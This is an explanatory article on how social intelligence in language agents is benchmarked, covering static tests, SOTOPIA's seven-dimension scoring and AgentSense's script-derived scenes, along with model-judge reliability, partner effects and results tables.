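# Social intelligence benchmarks for language agents in interactive scenarios, compared with persuasion and role-play evaluations

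## What social intelligence means and why its tests became interactive

Social intelligence is the ability to understand other people and act well in social situations. Benchmarks for it (standard sets of test tasks) used to consist of written questions. More recently, researchers have also tested it through conversation. They give a language agent a role and a goal in a scene and let it talk with other characters, which are usually language agents too. A language agent is a large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, prompted to pursue a goal over several turns in some environment. The researchers then score what each agent achieved and what it worked out about the others. Persuasion and role-play evaluations use much the same set-up to measure different things.

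### From Thorndike to NICE

The term "social intelligence" comes from psychology. In *Intelligence and Its Uses*, an article for Harper's Magazine, Edward Thorndike (1920) divided human intelligence into mechanical intelligence, which deals with things; abstract intelligence, which deals with ideas and symbols; and social intelligence, which he defined as the ability to "understand and manage" other people and act wisely in dealings with them. He noted that the best mechanic in a factory may fail as a foreman for lack of social intelligence. *AgentSense* (Mou, Liang and colleagues, 2024), one of the main benchmarks for language agents, takes its definition from the psychologists Walker and Foley, who in 1973 wrote of understanding others and acting wisely in social situations. Their definition omits "manage", but both definitions include understanding and acting, and a written question mostly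 tests understanding.

Thorndike suggested testing social intelligence by showing children photographs of faces and asking which lady they would turn to for help, but he immediately doubted that pictures could replace real people. He wrote that social intelligence needs "human beings to respond to" and time to adapt, with face, voice and gesture as tools.

Later research mostly supported him. In *Social Intelligence*, Weis and Süß (2005) reviewed the tests that psychologists had built for people. An early one, the George Washington Social Intelligence Test, had people pick the best ending to a joke or name the mental state behind a remark. Its scores correlated at up to 0.70 with verbal intelligence but did not correspond with other measures of social intelligence, so it may largely have measured verbal skill. Some tests of live behavior did better. Ford and Tisak (1983) rated people's conduct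 in an interview and found an ability distinct from academic intelligence. Frederiksen and colleagues (1984) had people play a doctor interviewing a patient, and the results had little relation to academic intelligence. But Stricker and Rock (1990) used a filmed interview and found no coherent pattern, so it remained unclear what the more lifelike tests measured.

In *NICE*, Qi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried to map the whole of social intelligence. They drew on eight classical theories and a panel of experts to divide it into 4 categories (Norm, Interaction, Cognition, Experience), 11 dimensions and 34 narrower facets, and wrote 137 test items to fit. Each item describes a situation and offers three responses, which the model must rank from best to worst, and only a fully correct order counts. In April 2026 they compared five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with 14 Chinese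 adults.

| Category | Dimension | What it covers | Models, % correct | People, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognition | Social Perception | reading social and emotional cues | 78.9 | 66.7 |
| Cognition | Social Understanding and Insight | inferring unspoken needs, beliefs and feelings | 80.6 | 81.5 |
| Interaction | Communication | fitting expression to context over several turns | 42.8 | 51.8 |
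| Interaction | Emotional Utilization | using emotional information to choose a response | 95.6 | 82.7 |
| Interaction | Relationship Management | building trust, influencing others without coercion | 85.1 | 84.6 |
| Interaction | Self-consistency | keeping a stable role and personality | 72.2 | 58.3 |
| Experience | Observational Imitation | learning behavior by watching | 63.9 | 60.7 |
| Experience | Adaptive Learning | adjusting to feedback | 78.9 | 68.5 |
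| Norm | Sociocultural Intelligence | knowing the rules of a culture | 67.2 | 71.4 |
| Norm | Social Responsibility | explaining decisions, protecting private information | 90.0 | 72.6 |
| Norm | Moral and Ethical Intelligence | moral judgment | 71.7 | 73.2 |

Overall, the models scored 75.1% and people scored 70.4%. The models were clearly behind only on Communication, where the widest gap was 52 points, on conversation over several turns. That gap is less reliable than it looks because Communication has only 12 items across six facets, or about two per facet, and on this facet Claude Opus 4.7 got everything right while Qwen3.6-plus got everything wrong. A failure on a question about a first meeting is more informative. Most people (71%) ranked "bowing at 180 degrees" as the worst response, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked it second every time, and GPT-5.5 explained the bow as politeness.

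NICE is a static test, a set of fixed questions about social situations with no interaction. Qi and colleagues recommend using it to find particular weaknesses, not to judge how a model combines its abilities in a live exchange.

### What a fixed question cannot show

The best-known static test is *SocialIQA* (Sap, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019), which has 37,588 multiple-choice questions about everyday events. In one, Alex spills food all over the floor, and the model must choose whether Alex will next want to taste the food, mop up, or run around in the mess. Crowd workers wrote the answers, and many of the wrong options are correct answers to a different question about the same event, which makes them harder to rule out by style alone. In 2019 the best model, BERT-large, scored 64.5% and people scored 84.4%, a gap that has since closed. Some of the right answers could be identified from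 the options alone. With the story and question removed, BERT-large still chose correctly 45.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

Other static tests target theory of mind, the ability to track what other people believe, want and feel. In the classic false-belief question, a bag holds popcorn but is labeled "chocolate", and the model must say what someone who reads the label but has never looked inside thinks is in the bag. Large models learned to answer such questions, but then failed when small details changed, such as when the bag was made transparent. The survey *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) attributes many of these errors to a poor grasp of the physical world, since a model trained on text has never seen a transparent bag, and not to a failure to represent beliefs. A wrong answer can therefore be as misleading about a model's social ability as a right one.

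A model can also predict someone correctly and then fail to act on the prediction. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, showed this with rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that played the same move for 100 rounds. Llama-2 70B, an open model from 2023, predicted the next move with 96.8% accuracy. They measured its play by regret, the reward a player gives up per round compared with the best possible reply. With +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, a player who picks at random against this opponent has a regret of 1.0. Llama-2's regret was 0.97, but it would have been 0.05 if the model had acted on its own predictions. Riemer and colleagues call the predictive skill literal theory of mind and the ability to adapt to a partner functional theory of mind, and they argue that most benchmarks measure only the literal kind.

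The split appears even within written tests. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, asked small open models what a character believed and then what the character would do. Llama-3.1-8B got the belief right 99.4% of the time but the behavior only 28.9%, well below the 50% expected from guessing between two options. Reminding the model of the character's mental state raised the behavior score to 63.2%, which suggests that much of the difficulty lay in using what it had already recognized. The gap was small on other question sets and in one case reversed, so language models don't always show it.

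In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether four techniques that raise scores on static theory-of-mind tests also improve live dialogue. Two of the techniques use prompts and two use further training, and the study applied them to GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, both from 2024. On tasks with a measurable result, such as working through a math problem with a simulated user, none produced a statistically significant gain. Some did help in emotional-support conversations, and GPT-4o's gains there were significant, but the largest overall improvement in one counseling test was 0.21 points on scores of about 7.5. When 100 people ranked replies from different versions, the differences were often too slight for them to notice.

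Static tests are still useful because they take few resources to run, have answer keys, and can isolate one skill. But they cannot show how an agent pursues a goal over many turns with someone who reacts to it.

### The parts of an interactive scenario

An interactive scenario is a described scene that agents play out turn by turn, with characters, goals and hidden information. An invented example is the sale of a used bicycle.

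1. The scene, which every agent sees. Mara has advertised a bicycle for 200 euros, and Theo has come to look at it.
2. The profiles, the character descriptions that the agents must play: age, job, personality, values. Mara is a nurse of 34, blunt, with no patience for haggling. Theo is a friendly student who watches his money.
3. The goals. Mara wants at least 150 euros. Theo wants to pay no more than 170. Neither sees the other's limit.
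4. Private information, a fact that one agent holds and that the others must infer or that its holder should keep secret. Mara moves abroad on Friday and cannot take the bicycle with her.
5. Turn-taking. Each agent receives the conversation so far and writes its next line or action, until someone leaves or the scene reaches a turn limit.
6. Scoring. If the bicycle sells for 160 euros, both agents have reached their goals. The score for how far an agent got is its goal completion. A separate question can test whether Theo's agent worked out why Mara was in a hurry.

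No answer key covers the middle of such a conversation, because Mara's best line depends on what Theo has just said. Static tests lack this dependence on the partner's replies. But if the partner model playing Theo accepts the first price offered, Mara's agent gets full marks for doing very little. In *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), two characters with private goals each receive seven scores. The agents' results depended heavily on the partner. The scenes that Mou and colleagues took from film scripts are more complex, with several goals and hidden facts.

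Researchers can use the same sale for all three kinds of evaluation. A social intelligence benchmark measures whether Mara's agent reached its social goal. A persuasion evaluation measures whether the agent changed Theo's mind, so the researchers need to know what he thought beforehand. Theo is the persuadee in this case, the person or model whose belief or behavior a persuader tries to change. A role-play evaluation checks whether the agent stayed in its role or showed role drift, in which an agent loses its assigned character or takes over the other party's, as when Mara starts talking like the buyer.

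The same transcript can be judged differently on social intelligence, persuasion and role-play. If Theo meant to pay 160 all along, Mara reached her goal without persuading him. If her agent pushes the price to 170 by talking like a smooth salesman, it negotiates well but portrays a blunt nurse poorly. The NICE framework can account for influencing people under Relationship Management and for keeping a role under Self-consistency, but its experts gave each of those dimensions only 5% of the total weight.

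### How to read the scores

Researchers often use a model judge, a language model that reads a transcript and scores it. Model judges are fast and cheap, but how good they appear depends on the test. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 of them on three benchmarks for judges, and only two ranked in the top three on all three benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on one benchmark and nineteenth on another.

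To compare two tests, researchers often ask how closely they order the same models. The usual measure is a rank correlation, Spearman's rho, which runs from 1 for the same order, through about 0 for no relation, to −1 for the exact reverse. Without ties the formula is

rho = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If two tests rank five models identically except that the top two swap places, Σd² is 2 and rho is 0.9. With so few models a high value means less than it seems to: 5 of the 120 possible orders reach 0.9 or more by luck.

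Persuasion results are often reported as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. If one persuader wins over 60 people in 100, its odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. If another wins over 50 in 100, its odds are 1. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 1.5, while a ratio of 1 would mean no difference. An odds ratio of 1.5 is easy to misread as "50% more people", but the increase here is from 50 to 60, or 20%.

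Rank correlations matter here because tests of one ability should rank models alike, a principle called convergent validity. Discriminant validity requires that these tests agree less with tests of other abilities. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) treats both as part of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. The George Washington test met neither requirement, since its results agreed with those of vocabulary tests and disagreed with those of other social intelligence tests.

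Two benchmarks can also rank models similarly because they share a scoring method. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. In a subset of reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests, sharing a model judge strongly predicted similar rankings, with a coefficient of 0.53. Once they accounted for that, sharing a concept did not predict similar rankings (−0.06). Two social intelligence benchmarks that both use model judges could therefore agree partly because of the judging. Desai and colleagues tested only single-turn tasks, to save computing time, so the size of the effect in interactive scenarios is unknown.

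## SOTOPIA: two characters, private goals and seven scores

Zhou and colleagues built SOTOPIA at Carnegie Mellon University in 2023, and researchers were still testing new models on it in November 2026. Each episode is a single meeting between two characters, and a model judge scores the episode afterward.

### One episode, step by step

SOTOPIA has 90 scenarios and 40 characters. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4 write most of them. Their prompts included items from older datasets, such as SocialIQA and a collection of negotiations over Craigslist listings. They then corrected the output by hand and discarded a tenth of the scenarios.

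Each scenario has a public part and two private goals. In one scenario, a man is selling an antique chair on his patio for $100. The buyer's goal is to pay $80 and the seller's is to get $90, so no price satisfies both. An agent can therefore get a goal score below 10 without having played badly.

Next come the characters. A profile lists name, age, job and pronouns, then personality traits, moral values, a style of making decisions, a piece of public information and a secret. There are five types of relationship, and the type decides how much of the profile the other side can see:

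- Family members, friends and romantic partners see everything except the secret.
- Acquaintances see the name, occupation, pronouns and public information.
- Strangers see nothing.

An agent's best approach depends on what it can see of the other character's profile. For example, an agent that wants a romantic partner to stop texting during a video call might appeal to good manners if the partner's profile shows that they value conformity, or talk about hurt feelings if it shows that they are caring. A stranger would have to learn these traits through conversation. Some scenarios also rule out certain relationships (a family dinner needs relatives). Within those limits, each scenario gets five pairs of characters, for a total of 450 tasks.

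The agents then take turns. At each turn, an agent chooses one of five actions: speak, make a gesture such as a smile or a hug, do something physical such as playing music or calling 911, do nothing, or leave. It also writes out what it says or does. The environment only adds this text to the history, so if an agent calls 911, no ambulance arrives unless one of the agents writes about it.

An episode ends when someone leaves or after 20 turns. Zhou and colleagues chose this limit because people could finish most tasks within it. Nothing carries over to the next episode, though a later version, LIFELONG-SOTOPIA, links episodes.

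### Seven scores and one average

Under the scoring scheme, SOTOPIA-EVAL, the judge explains each score in writing before giving a whole number. The last two columns show GPT-4's average scores as a player in 2023 and how much each adds to its overall score, the unweighted mean of all seven.

| Dimension | Range | What the judge looks for | GPT-4's average | Contribution to overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
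| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | how far the agent achieved its social goal | 7.62 | 1.09 |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | natural behavior that fits the profile | 9.28 | 1.33 |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | new and important information gained | 3.73 | 0.53 |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | whether the relationship got better or worse, including effects on reputation | 1.94 | 0.28 |
| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | money, goods or job prospects gained or lost | 0.81 | 0.12 |
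| Secret | −10 to 0 | whether the agent let slip what it wanted to hide | −0.14 | −0.02 |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | breaches of norms or laws | −0.07 | −0.01 |

The overall score is

(7.62 + 9.28 + 3.73 + 1.94 + 0.81 − 0.14 − 0.07) / 7 = 23.17 / 7 = 3.31.

The highest possible average is 40/7, or 5.71, because two of the seven dimensions have a maximum of 5 and two have a maximum of 0. The lowest is −4.29. Reading the result as a score out of ten therefore makes it look worse than it is.

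Believability accounts for 9.28 of GPT-4's 23.17 points, or 40%, while goal completion accounts for 33%. An agent that chatted pleasantly in character but achieved nothing could still get an overall score of 1.33, compared with 1.87 for the weakest model in the 2023 study.

The best models differ much less in believability. GPT-3.5, OpenAI's previous model, scored 9.15 on it, almost the same as GPT-4. GPT-3.5's overall score works out at 2.93, and believability accounts for only 5% of the gap in overall score between the two models, compared with 44% for goal completion. The goal score is therefore usually more useful for comparing models, and later studies tend to report it first.

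Papers also disagree about the range of the financial score. *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (Wang, Chong and colleagues, 2026) gives it as 0 to 10. On that scale a financial loss can't receive a negative score, and the highest possible overall score rises from 5.71 to 6.43. Anyone comparing overall scores between papers needs to check which range the judge received.

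### Checking the judge against people

GPT-4 also scored the episodes, so Zhou and colleagues checked whether its scores resembled human ones. They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to score 222 episodes, 42 of which had at least one human player. Of 235 workers, 43 passed the qualifying test. Each episode was scored by two of them on all seven dimensions, and the average of their scores served as the human score.

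The comparison used Pearson's correlation, which also runs from −1 to 1 but compares the scores themselves and not just their order. When models were the players, GPT-4's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.71 for goals, 0.62 for financial benefits, 0.56 for relationships, 0.45 for believability, 0.33 for both knowledge and social rules, and 0.22 for secrets. When people were the players, the correlation for goals was 0.78, but most of the others were lower than for models, including financial benefits at 0.34 and believability at 0.27. Zhou and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 could stand in for human raters on some dimensions when it judges models, but only on goals when it judges people.

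The judge's scores differ from the human ratings partly because the human raters disagreed with each other. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the two workers' agreement was only 0.20 on believability and 0.38 on goals. This is a problem for the overall score, since its largest component is one on which people agreed poorly.

The workers agreed almost perfectly on the scores for secrets (0.95), probably because most agents leaked nothing and got a 0. With so few leaks, the judge's correlation of 0.22 depends on a handful of episodes and may be a rough estimate.

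When the judge and people disagreed, the judge was more often too generous, especially on secrets and social rules. On social rules, it gave GPT-4 an average of −0.07, while people gave it −0.36. The near-zero penalties in the table therefore understate how often agents misbehave. More detailed scoring instructions didn't help, and on social rules they lowered the correlation from 0.33 to −0.59.

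### The 2023 results

Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Meta's Llama-2-70b-chat and MosaicML's MPT-30b-chat, pairing each model with every other. All four are now obsolete, but some of the patterns in their scores have lasted. GPT-4 had the highest goal score at 7.62, followed by GPT-3.5 at 6.45, Llama-2 at 5.38 and MPT at 4.10.

People also rated a sample of the episodes, without MPT. They put the models in the same order but further apart:

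| Score | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion, GPT-4 as judge | 7.62 | 6.45 | 5.38 |
| Goal completion, people as judges | 7.30 | 5.19 | 4.27 |
| Believability, GPT-4 as judge | 9.28 | 9.15 | 8.10 |
| Believability, people as judges | 7.63 | 6.80 | 4.28 |

GPT-4 is unlikely to have won because it was scoring its own performance, since human ratings give it a bigger lead on goals. The more serious problem with its judging is Llama-2's believability, which it scored at 8.10 and people scored at 4.28. Llama-2 often failed to stay in character, move the conversation along or respond to what the other agent had said, and people seem to have marked it down for this far more than GPT-4 did.

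Llama-2's results were also surprising because it had matched or beaten GPT-3.5 on several static tests of language understanding. Zhou and colleagues suggest the reason is that Llama-2 had received less training on human feedback and conversations with users, though they didn't test this.

Weak models lowered the scores of stronger partners, because most of the scenarios need some cooperation. In one, two strangers at a party try to find out whether they have a friend in common. GPT-4 asked Llama-2 whether it knew certain people, got no answer, pointed this out, and still made no progress. Both agents failed, although only Llama-2 was at fault. A model's average score in SOTOPIA therefore depends partly on the other models in the study.

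None of the models reliably kept their characters' secrets. In one scene, two prisoners talk before an execution, and Sasha, a police officer, has to persuade Lily, a lawyer, to confess. The model playing Sasha began by revealing the secret in her profile, that she had covered up a crime for her brother. Lily praised her courage and refused to confess.

Models could also be inventive. In another scene, a friend asked GPT-4's character to take a turn driving on a road trip. GPT-4 suggested pulling over to rest, instead of refusing.

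### SOTOPIA-hard and the human players

To compare models with people, Zhou and colleagues chose the 20 tasks that were hardest for GPT-4 and called them SOTOPIA-hard. They measured difficulty as the gap between the best score any model might plausibly get on a task and the worst score GPT-4 might plausibly get. The best score was estimated as that model's average plus three standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical distance of a score from the average), and the worst as GPT-4's average minus three standard deviations, with both estimates kept within the scale.

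A task is therefore more likely to count as "hard" if a model's scores on it vary widely. For example, suppose scores run from 0 to 10 and the best any model might do is 10. A task on which GPT-4 averages 7 with a standard deviation of 2 has a worst plausible result of 1 and a gap of 9. A task on which it averages 5 with a standard deviation of 0.5 has a worst plausible result of 3.5 and a gap of 6.5. The second task counts as easier even though GPT-4 does worse on it. Still, the other models struggled with the same 20 tasks, so the selection wasn't peculiar to GPT-4.

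People then played these tasks through a chat interface, 20 times with each other and 40 times with GPT-4, without knowing what their partner was. With GPT-4 as judge, the goal scores were:

- GPT-4 playing with a person: 4.85
- a person playing with GPT-4: 5.95
- a person playing with another person: 6.15

Human raters gave 5.25, 6.53 and 6.05. By their scores, only the people who played with GPT-4 did significantly better than it, so the human advantage is real but less certain than the first set of numbers suggests. The tasks were also chosen because GPT-4 was bad at them, and nobody looked for the 20 that people find hardest, so the gap of just over a point is weak evidence about social ability in general.

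The transcripts show more clearly what went wrong. In one scene, the buyer of a Samsung phone advertised at $650 has a target price of $454. GPT-4 sometimes opened by offering exactly $454, so any concession to the seller took the price above the target. Human buyers opened at about $400 and often closed the deal below $454. Opening at the target is an obvious mistake, especially since the instructions for bargaining scenes promise buyers a bonus for getting below it.

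GPT-4 also gave up too easily. When two characters had to agree on what music to play, it tended to propose that each choose a few songs, while people kept pushing for their own choice. It's debatable whether holding out shows more social intelligence, since splitting the playlist is a decent thing to do with a friend. But the goal score rewards holding out, and doing so didn't visibly hurt people's relationship scores, which were 0.60 with GPT-4 and 0.80 with each other, compared with 0.70 for GPT-4.

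GPT-4 also used more words per turn than humans did, 45.5 compared with 16.8. It habitually repeated what the other side had said before answering. Zhou and colleagues attributed this to training on human feedback, which they said had made the model too helpful. The same explanation would also fit its soft bargaining, since a model trained to please the other side will tend to bargain poorly.

### Scores since 2023

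Later papers use a different hard set under the same name. It has 70 tasks, made up of 14 scenarios with five pairs of characters each. Gong, Xu and colleagues (2026) call it the official set in *Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents*. Scores on it aren't directly comparable with the 2023 figures, which come from 20 tasks.

SOTOPIA scores from different papers aren't always comparable either. Sotopia-RL, a small agent trained on SOTOPIA-style ratings, scored 8.31 for goals on the full benchmark and 7.17 on the hard set when Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o as both partner and judge. It scored 4.79 and 3.00 when Gong and colleagues paired it with a much smaller partner and used DeepSeek-v4-pro as the judge. That difference of about four points is larger than the gap between GPT-4 and MPT in 2023.

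Changing only the judge can shift a score by more than a point. In *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had three models judge another trained agent on the hard set. Claude Sonnet 4 gave it 7.31, GPT-4o 7.85 and Llama 3.1 70B 8.58. They also found that reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, did worse than GPT-4o when each model played both characters. On the hard set, GPT-4o scored 6.97, OpenAI's o1 5.69 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 5.67. When GPT-4o was the partner instead, o1 rose to 6.65 and Gemini to 6.70, so a large part of their apparent weakness came from pairing each model with itself.

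The partner effect has since turned out to run in both directions. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SocialRL*, tested GPT-5.5 with four partners on the hard set and on 259 scenes from a related collection, SOTOPIA-π:

| GPT-5.5's partner | SOTOPIA-π, goals achieved | Hard set, goal score (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.0% | 8.49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 8.77 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 75.3% | 7.75 |
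| GPT-5.5 | 78.9% | 6.95 |

On SOTOPIA-π, GPT-5.5 does better with a stronger partner, as GPT-4 did in 2023. On the hard set, it does worst when its partner is also GPT-5.5, probably because the hard scenes contain more conflict. A capable partner helps when the two characters' goals are compatible and hinders when they aren't. The average of 7.99 on the hard set is difficult to interpret because two of the four partners were small models that may have given in easily.

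The newest scores on the hard set are from November 2026. In *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-v4-Flash in three ways. Without reasoning, the models scored 7.92 and 8.02 for goals. With reasoning, they scored 8.19 and 8.09, so reasoning no longer seems to lower the scores. They scored highest, 8.66 and 8.41, when the conversation was presented as a series of software tool calls, which lets a model keep its earlier reasoning from turn to turn.

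All of these scores are well above the roughly 6 that people reached in 2023, although the tasks have changed. The models still make the bargaining mistake, however. Chen and colleagues examined a scene in which the agent should buy an item for about $14. In ordinary conversation, the two models opened below $14 in only 2 of 60 episodes, and both of those episodes ended without a deal. With tool calls, they opened below $14 in 10 of 30 episodes. All ten ended in a purchase, but at $14.50 to $16, which was still above the target. The researchers chose this scene because tool calls had helped there, so the improvement may be smaller elsewhere.

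The latest flagship models have little room left to improve on the goal scale, at least against a weak partner. In *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted SOTOPIA's situations into new scenarios and ran thirteen models on them with a small partner, Qwen3-8B. GPT-6 Astra had the highest goal score, 9.75, but that was only about 0.6 points above the 9.12 of GPT-4o, a 2024 model more than two years older. All the others except Qwen3-8B itself scored between those two. Even among the conversations that the judge rated 8 or more for goals, 36% failed a separate check of whether the agreed plan worked and whether the conversation supported it.

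## AgentSense: scenes from film scripts, several goals and hidden facts

AgentSense takes its scenes from film and television scripts. Mou and colleagues, at Fudan University and ByteDance, chose this source because they thought SOTOPIA, where two characters pursue one goal each, mostly in situations that GPT-4 wrote, was too narrow and too simple. An AgentSense scene has two to five characters, who often have several goals each, and some hold a private fact that the others have to work out. The final version of the study came out in April 2025, but all eleven models in it date from 2023 and 2024.

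### From a script to a scene

AgentSense takes the idea of using scripts from the sociologist Erving Goffman, whose dramaturgical theory (1959) describes social life as a theatrical performance in which people take on roles in different settings. The theory contributes little else, since neither the goals nor the scores depend on it. Even if Goffman was right, scripted scenes may not resemble everyday life, and Mou and colleagues acknowledge that some of theirs are more dramatic than real ones.

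The scripts cover nine titles, including *The Silence of the Lambs*, *The Social Network* and *Harry Potter*. Two sitcoms, *Friends* and *Derry Girls*, supply 60% of the dialogue, which may be why 54% of the finished scenes take place at home or among friends and family. Another 37% are set in places such as schools and offices, and 9% in public or online.

GPT-4o did most of the work, in four stages:

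1. Cutting up the script. GPT-4o divides it into episodes wherever the time, place or cast changes, and then divides the episodes into scenes. For each situation it writes a one-paragraph background that sets things up without revealing what happens.
2. Extracting the goals. GPT-4o lists what each character wants and rewrites the situation so that no goal depends on another character's goal. It then rewrites or deletes any goal that nobody could achieve or judge through conversation, such as a physical action ("fix the television"), something too subjective ("maintain dignity") or something trivial ("join the conversation").
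3. Finding private facts. If one character knows something that the others don't, GPT-4o writes a question and answer about it. The character receives the answer as a secret, and the question becomes a test for everyone else. GPT-4o also writes three wrong answers and revises them to look more like the right one.
4. Removing identifying details. GPT-4o replaces telltale places, such as the Facebook headquarters, and empty slots replace the original characters. The result is a template.

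One example starts from a *Friends* scene in which Chandler finds out during a party that Monica has a secret. In the template, X has noticed something unusual about Y at a party. X wants to learn the secret and make lighthearted jokes, and Y wants to hide it. Y has been taking a gym course, and X has found a photo of Y in a gym. After the conversation, X must say whether Y's secret is a pet monkey, a part-time job, a gym course or a visit to colleagues. The photo largely reveals the answer before the conversation begins, and this problem affects the scores on private facts.

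Each template then gets five different casts. Replacing characters at random could produce implausible casts, such as two 50-year-old students in a middle school, so the procedure first identifies the ages, jobs, genders and relationships the scene requires and then generates characters to fit. The 245 templates yield 1,225 scenarios with 859 character profiles. Only 363 of the scenarios, or 30%, involve private facts.

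Six graduate students split into two groups of three, and one group checked each template. They checked whether each goal was achievable and clear enough to judge, and whether the private facts had leaked into the background that everyone sees. Agreement within the two groups was 0.79 and 0.61, where 1 is perfect. The 37 templates that a group could not settle by majority vote went to the other group.

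Mou and colleagues sorted the goals using ERG (existence, relatedness and growth) theory to show that the goals cover a wide range of motives. The psychologist Clayton Alderfer proposed the theory in 1969 as a simpler version of Maslow's hierarchy of needs.

| Need | What it covers | Goal types in AgentSense |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | physical needs and safety | getting information, giving information |
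| Relatedness | relationships with others | building a relationship, maintaining one, identifying with a group |
| Growth | respect and self-development | cooperation, competition, resolving conflict |

The eight goal types are more useful than the three needs, which fit them loosely. Asking a friend for gossip counts as an existence need, like food and shelter, and making up after a quarrel counts as growth rather than relatedness.

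### Playing and scoring a scene

Each agent receives its profile, the background, its goals and its private fact, if it has one, along with instructions to pursue the goals while hiding its secrets as much as possible. One agent opens with "Hi there!", and the agents then speak in random order for up to 15 turns in total. With five characters, that is about three turns each, which isn't much time to resolve a conflict.

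Afterward, Mou and colleagues ask whether each goal was achieved, yes or no. They ask the agent itself, the other agents in the scene, and three outside judges that read the transcript: GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-72b and Llama-3-70b. A character's goal completion is the share of its goals that received a yes. To compare models, they mainly use the outside judges' majority vote. With only two options, a judge doesn't have to distinguish a 6 from a 7, as it would in SOTOPIA, but it can't record that an agent nearly succeeded.

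The score for private facts is the share of multiple-choice questions an agent answers correctly. With four options, guessing at random gives 25%.

### The profile sensitivity index

AgentSense also uses the five casts to test whether an agent does equally well whoever it plays. It measures this with the profile sensitivity index (PSI), which is the standard deviation of the scores within a template, averaged over all templates. A lower PSI means the scores vary less from cast to cast.

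Suppose the five casts of one template score 100, 80, 100, 60 and 80 for goals. The mean is 84, so the deviations are 16, −4, 16, −24 and −4, and their squares add up to 1,120. Dividing by five gives 224, and the square root of that, the standard deviation, is about 15. If a second template scored 80 with every cast, its standard deviation would be 0, and the PSI over the two templates would be the average, 7.5.

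GPT-4o has a PSI of 7.0 for goals, while the three Llama-2 models have about 22. Mou and colleagues conclude that models with more social intelligence are also less sensitive to the character they play. The pattern is partly arithmetic. A model that achieved every goal would have a PSI of 0 however it played the characters, so models with high goal scores tend to have a low PSI.

Chance also raises the PSI. The agents ran at a temperature of 1, which makes replies vary between runs, so even the same cast would score differently each time. Mou and colleagues ran one scenario from each template three times, and GPT-3.5's average goal score over these 245 scenarios had a standard deviation of 0.90 between runs. If the scenarios vary independently, the standard deviation for a single scenario is √245 times as large, or about 14, compared with GPT-3.5's PSI of 10.0. The same calculation for GPT-4o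 gives about 5, compared with its PSI of 7.0. Three runs are too few for a precise estimate, but random variation could explain much of the PSI, and for some models perhaps all of it.

The study's other finding on profiles is that changing the characters made no significant difference in over 92% of templates. This comes from a chi-square test that compares the variance within a template with the variance across all scenarios:

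χ² = (n − 1)s² / σ²,

where n is 5, s² is the variance within the template and σ² is the overall variance. A template counted as abnormal if the two differed significantly for more than five of the eleven models, which happened in 18 of the 245.

The test compares the variance of the five scores within a template with the variance of scores overall. If profiles didn't matter, the scores within a template should vary much less than scores in general, because the situation and goals are the same. A result of "no significant difference" would therefore be consistent with profiles mattering a great deal. The test is also very weak with only five scores, because the variance within a template has to be about 2.4 times the overall variance to count as significantly larger at the usual 5% level. So the 92% figure is poor evidence that agents do equally well in any role.

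Some of the 18 abnormal templates included a goal that went against common values, such as smoking or having an emotional outburst, and the result could depend on both the character's personality and the model's safety training. Others, especially emotional scenes with several characters, needed personal details that the new profiles didn't include.

### Which goals the models achieved

In the main test, one model played all the characters in a scene. The table gives the percentage of goals achieved according to each rater.

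| Model | Itself | Other agents | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-72b | Llama-3-70b | Majority of judges | PSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.5 | 86.3 | 88.5 | 89.0 | 81.6 | 88.4 | 7.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14b | 86.6 | 84.2 | 88.4 | 89.8 | 80.5 | 88.1 | 8.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72b | 90.7 | 85.9 | 88.3 | 89.0 | 78.6 | 87.7 | 8.2 |
| Llama-3-70b | 80.4 | 77.3 | 86.2 | 87.6 | 79.9 | 86.3 | 8.9 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 90.2 | 76.6 | 82.1 | 84.4 | 77.3 | 82.6 | 10.0 |
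| Mistral-7b | 95.2 | 87.3 | 79.3 | 84.1 | 77.8 | 82.4 | 12.4 |
| Llama-3-8b | 87.6 | 67.3 | 79.9 | 82.6 | 75.1 | 80.7 | 12.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7b | 86.2 | 61.9 | 77.1 | 79.3 | 72.0 | 77.4 | 13.1 |
| Llama-2-7b | 83.4 | 62.7 | 52.7 | 57.7 | 55.4 | 55.8 | 21.9 |
| Llama-2-70b | 85.7 | 65.7 | 33.8 | 42.4 | 73.8 | 45.5 | 22.3 |
| Llama-2-13b | 48.0 | 10.3 | 17.4 | 30.1 | 72.2 | 30.9 | 21.8 |

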